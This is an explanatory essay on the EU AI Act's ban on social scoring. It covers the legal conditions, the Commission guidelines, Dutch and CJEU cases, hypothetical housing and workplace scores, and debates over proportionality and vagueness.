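Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Scoring is illegal only if all of the following are true:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system for it.
- The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time".
- It relies on their social behaviour, or on personal or personality characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
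- The score leads to worse treatment, which either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Under Recital 12, software that only carries out rules written by people doesn't count. Ana's town could therefore probably keep its points list without breaking this article, and so could a European Meritown with all 389 rules. If the town instead trained a model on labellers' answers, the Act would apply, even if the model gave every resident the same score as the list.

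The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the other conditions more broadly. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. A single rating based on one specific situation isn't enough, but one based on months of camera footage from a refugee camp would be. A score can be a number, a rank or a label, and it may come from a different organisation than the one that acts on it. The ban can still apply if an official reviews the result, as long as the software's score plays "a sufficiently important role".

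Under the ban, treatment can count as worse without causing measurable harm, as when someone is singled out for an extra inspection. The Commission adds that rewards may count too, because everyone who doesn't get one is treated less well. A city that trained a model to choose good residents for cheaper heating wouldn't be exempt just because it took nothing away from the others.

### From public authorities to companies

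The Commission's first draft, in 2021, was narrower. As *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation* quotes it, the ban covered only scores of people's "trustworthiness" produced "by public authorities or on their behalf". Later that year, a compromise text from the EU Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, extended the ban to private actors. The final article doesn't mention trustworthiness or public authorities, and the legislators' explanation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 31*, refers to scoring "by public or private actors".

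The article can therefore reach a company that sells landlords a rating of people's character, which the argument from state neutrality can't.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the provisions for enforcing it followed on 2 August. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is €70 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a letting agency with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. Each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so a city could face a large fine in one country for a score that would bring no fine in another.

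### What the Commission would allow

The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But regulators will probably start from the Commission's examples, which mostly sort data into what an organisation may and may not hold against someone:

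| Who is scoring | Data that may count | Data that may not |
|---|---|---|
| A tax office choosing returns to inspect | Income, property, cars | Social habits, internet connections |
| A welfare agency looking for fraud | Lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit | A spouse's nationality, social media activity, performance at work |
| A job centre deciding whom to support | Age, education | Marital status, chronic illness, addiction |
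| A lender assessing a borrower | Income, expenses, other financial circumstances | Unrelated personal characteristics |

The Commission also objects to a public authority using applicants' internet connections, family status or level of education to look for fraud in student housing grants. But it would let a car insurer charge more when a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Employers may carry out "specific employee evaluations", and passengers may keep rating drivers, since adding up human ratings doesn't necessarily involve AI.

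More specific laws provide much of the regulation of credit scoring. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant financial information and forbids them to use data from social networks or sensitive data, such as information about health. EU legislators decided in this directive which facts may count against someone, as American legislators did for car insurance, whereas the AI Act has no comparable list.

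### The Dutch childcare benefits affair and SyRI

The Commission's hardest examples resemble events in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. Its software for selecting applications to check treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake. They also denied the usual repayment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Many families fell deep into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

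The European Commission describes a system much like this one as breaking both parts of the ban, because it used irrelevant data and led to ruinous penalties. These were separate wrongs, so removing nationality from the software would have protected some parents from suspicion but would not have helped a mother born in Rotterdam who had to repay a year's benefit because of one missing form.

The affair also shows a risk in the exemption for lawful scoring. Recital 31 exempts "lawful evaluation practices" that have a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. But until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted that the law required officials to reclaim the full amount, so for years the harsh treatment looked lawful. The Commission says that national law must itself comply with EU law, and that the treatment must still be justified and proportionate. Those requirements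 would help parents only if a court was willing to disagree with the national legislature.

In February 2020, five years before the AI Act's ban applied, a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) under human rights law. SyRI let public bodies combine their records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits and housing to find people who might be committing fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they found the system too opaque for anyone to check properly and held that the law behind it violated the right to private life.

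Data protection law has also been applied to such systems. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, reports that the Dutch data protection authority ruled on FSV, a register in which the tax authority recorded suspicions of fraud. It found that the tax authority had no legal basis for processing the data and hadn't defined the purpose of the processing well enough.

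### Two judgments on credit scores

Credit bureaus often say that they only supply a number and the lender makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known bureau, made this argument after it gave a lender unfavourable information about an applicant and the lender turned the applicant down. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

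The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could face a gap in legal protection, because the bureau would say it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the bureau had arrived at the score.

In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the bureau claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator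 or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

These rights are useful because they would let Ana learn that she would have got the phone if she had paid one more bill on time, and object if the bill wasn't hers. If it was, a clear and truthful explanation satisfies the court, even if she thinks nobody should lose a phone contract over one late bill. The judgments help people find out what standard a score is based on, but give them little power to change it.

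The Commission cites the SCHUFA case as an example of the kind of evaluation that Article 5(1)(c) can cover. Such a score is banned only if it also meets the other conditions, especially those on what data it uses and what happens to people who score badly.

### A town's housing score and an employer's attitude score

Suppose Ana's town trains a model on a year of records about bills and volunteering, and its housing office refuses a flat to anyone the model scores below zero. A local employer uses software to rate each worker's "good attitude" from 1 to 10, based on a year of staff messages and managers' notes. Anyone rated below 4 misses a €300 bonus, and the company uses the rating for nothing else.

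| | Town's housing score | Employer's attitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system assess people over time? | Yes | Yes |
| Are they treated worse because of it? | Yes, they can't get a flat | Yes, they lose €300 |
| Is the context unrelated to the data? | Yes, at least for volunteering | No, it is all about work |
| Is the treatment unjustified or disproportionate? | Very probably | Arguable |
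| Likely result | Banned | Probably allowed |

The town's score closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, in which a city withdraws benefits from residents who volunteer too little, return library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

The town can't make its model legal by changing the weights. Ana is refused a flat if the model gives volunteering little weight, and she can have one if it gives volunteering more. Both versions break the law because the town would still be using volunteering records to decide who gets housing. The article doesn't set a standard for judging which version describes the better resident.

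The employer's score is probably legal even if it relies on a terrible definition of a good attitude. For example, software trained on managers' notes might treat complaints as a sign of a bad attitude and give a 3 to an employee who keeps reporting a broken fire door. Under Article 5(1)(c), she could argue only that losing €300 was unjustified or disproportionate, but other rules may protect her. EU law protects some whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI tools for managing workers among the "high-risk" uses, which are legal but subject to extra requirements. If the software judged her attitude from her face or voice, a separate ban on inferring emotions at work would probably apply.

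If the employer sold the ratings to landlords, this would probably be illegal, because attitude at work would affect where people can live. If it kept the ratings to itself but dismissed everyone rated below 4, the penalty might well be disproportionate. In both cases the score and its idea of a good attitude stay the same, so the ban mainly limits where a judgement can be used and how much damage it can do. Michael Walzer would have approved of the first limit, since he wanted to stop success in one part of life from determining everything else.

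### Disproportionate by whose standard?

A judge can't say that refusing Ana a flat is disproportionate to two late bills without some view of how bad it is to pay bills late. The European Commission more or less admits this when it tells regulators to take account of "general ethical considerations and principles for fairness and social justice". People disagree about those principles for the same reasons they disagree about what makes a good resident.

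European courts usually approach such questions by asking whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit. The town's aim might be to get the rent paid on time. Refusing flats to people who pay late would help somewhat. But if Ana pays late because her wages arrive on the 5th, making the rent due on the 6th might work just as well, and the town could test this. If no milder measure worked, a court would have to weigh reliable rent for the town against a home for Ana. That requires deciding how much each should count, as the points list also did, although a judge must at least give reasons for the decision in a particular case.

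Deciding which contexts are "unrelated" is also a matter of judgement. The Commission says that internet connections "do not seem relevant" to fraud in housing grants, but a student who claims a grant for living away from home and always goes online from her parents' house may well be lying about her address. Perhaps the Commission had weaker evidence in mind. But if anything that improves a prediction counts as related, the ban will prohibit very little. Otherwise, someone has to decide which correlations justify treating people differently, as in the American dispute over insurers' use of credit scores.

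The Commission's examples of acceptable scoring contain views of good conduct. It would let an online shop give faster refunds to customers who return few items, because this rewards "positive behaviour". A customer who returns a lot of clothes because standard sizes don't fit her might not agree that she has behaved worse. The Commission would also let authorities consider "behavioural compliance" in refugee camps when deciding on resettlement or employment, if they follow migration law and treat people proportionately. Some people would see that as a reasonable check on conduct, but others would see it as scoring obedience when the stakes are very high.

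None of this makes the ban arbitrary, because people who disagree about whether volunteering matters more than paying bills can still agree that nobody should lose their home over an overdue library book. A court that strikes down only the worst penalties needs a much less complete view of good conduct than a town that ranks all its residents. Disagreement will matter more when a score is somewhat relevant and the penalty is moderately harsh, which is probably the case for most real scores.

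In those cases, under the guidelines, whoever supplies or uses the score must explain how the system works, where its data came from and why the treatment is justified when a regulator asks. National regulators then decide whether the explanation is good enough, and courts can overrule them. The final say on how much a late bill may count against Ana therefore passes from the town to regulators and courts, not to her or her neighbours.

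### Is the ban too narrow?

The EU's data protection authorities, in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* on the first draft, asked for a ban on any type of social scoring by governments or companies. Legislators extended the ban to companies but kept the conditions about context and proportionality. A critic could object that the ban doesn't cover hand-written lists, because they aren't AI, and might not cover the letting agency that gave Ana a 5 based on three messages. The agency used messages about a flat to decide about a flat, and a regulator might not consider three messages an evaluation over time.

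A ban on all scoring would be unworkable, because schools grade pupils, lenders estimate risks, and many countries give penalty points to dangerous drivers. A ban needs conditions that separate these practices from a general score of citizens, and context and severity are sensible ones. Scores that aren't banned may still have to comply with data protection and discrimination law, and the Act lists credit scoring and the sorting of job applications as high-risk uses.

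This reply depends on the high-risk rules being good. Smuha and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, objected that the draft rules gave the companies that supply AI too much discretion "to decide on politically charged matters". Legislators later required some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. But companies can still write their own definition of a good employee, even when they have to document it.

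### Is it too vague?

*Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation* asked in 2021 how anyone could characterise what is "unjustified or disproportionate", and whether organisations such as credit bureaus would be exempt. The worry is reasonable, since a mistake can cost a company 7% of its turnover. A cautious firm might abandon a useful score while a competitor more willing to risk a penalty keeps a similar one.

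The Commission has since answered the question about credit bureaus, and its other examples make the clearest cases easier to recognise. When regulators set a fine, they must also consider whether the company broke the rules intentionally and how far it cooperated. A more exact rule could be easier to evade. If the law specifically banned the use of volunteering records in housing decisions, a town could use attendance at public meetings instead. Courts already apply broad terms such as "proportionate" in many areas of law, and their judgments gradually make the terms more precise.

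There seem to be no judgments yet under the European Union's ban on social scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) reported in or before March 2026 that no authority had announced any action under the ban. No case appears to have been publicly reported since then, although regulators may have investigated or warned organisations privately. It is too early to tell whether this is because organisations are obeying the ban, because it covers very little, or because nobody is looking hard for violations.

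### Changes in 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. These powers apply to the companies that build the models, while national regulators oversee the letting agency that uses one to score Ana.

Legislators also amended the Act in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but left the wording on social scoring unchanged. The new bans took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing, so legislators could still widen the ban on social scoring.

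Another part of the amendment may matter more to cities that score people. It lets organisations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The legislators were thinking partly of tools that assess applications for public permits and could shut some groups out. A city could use ethnicity data, instead of nationality as a rough substitute, to check whether its model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another. It would still have to choose among the measures of fairness that people in Amsterdam disagreed about.
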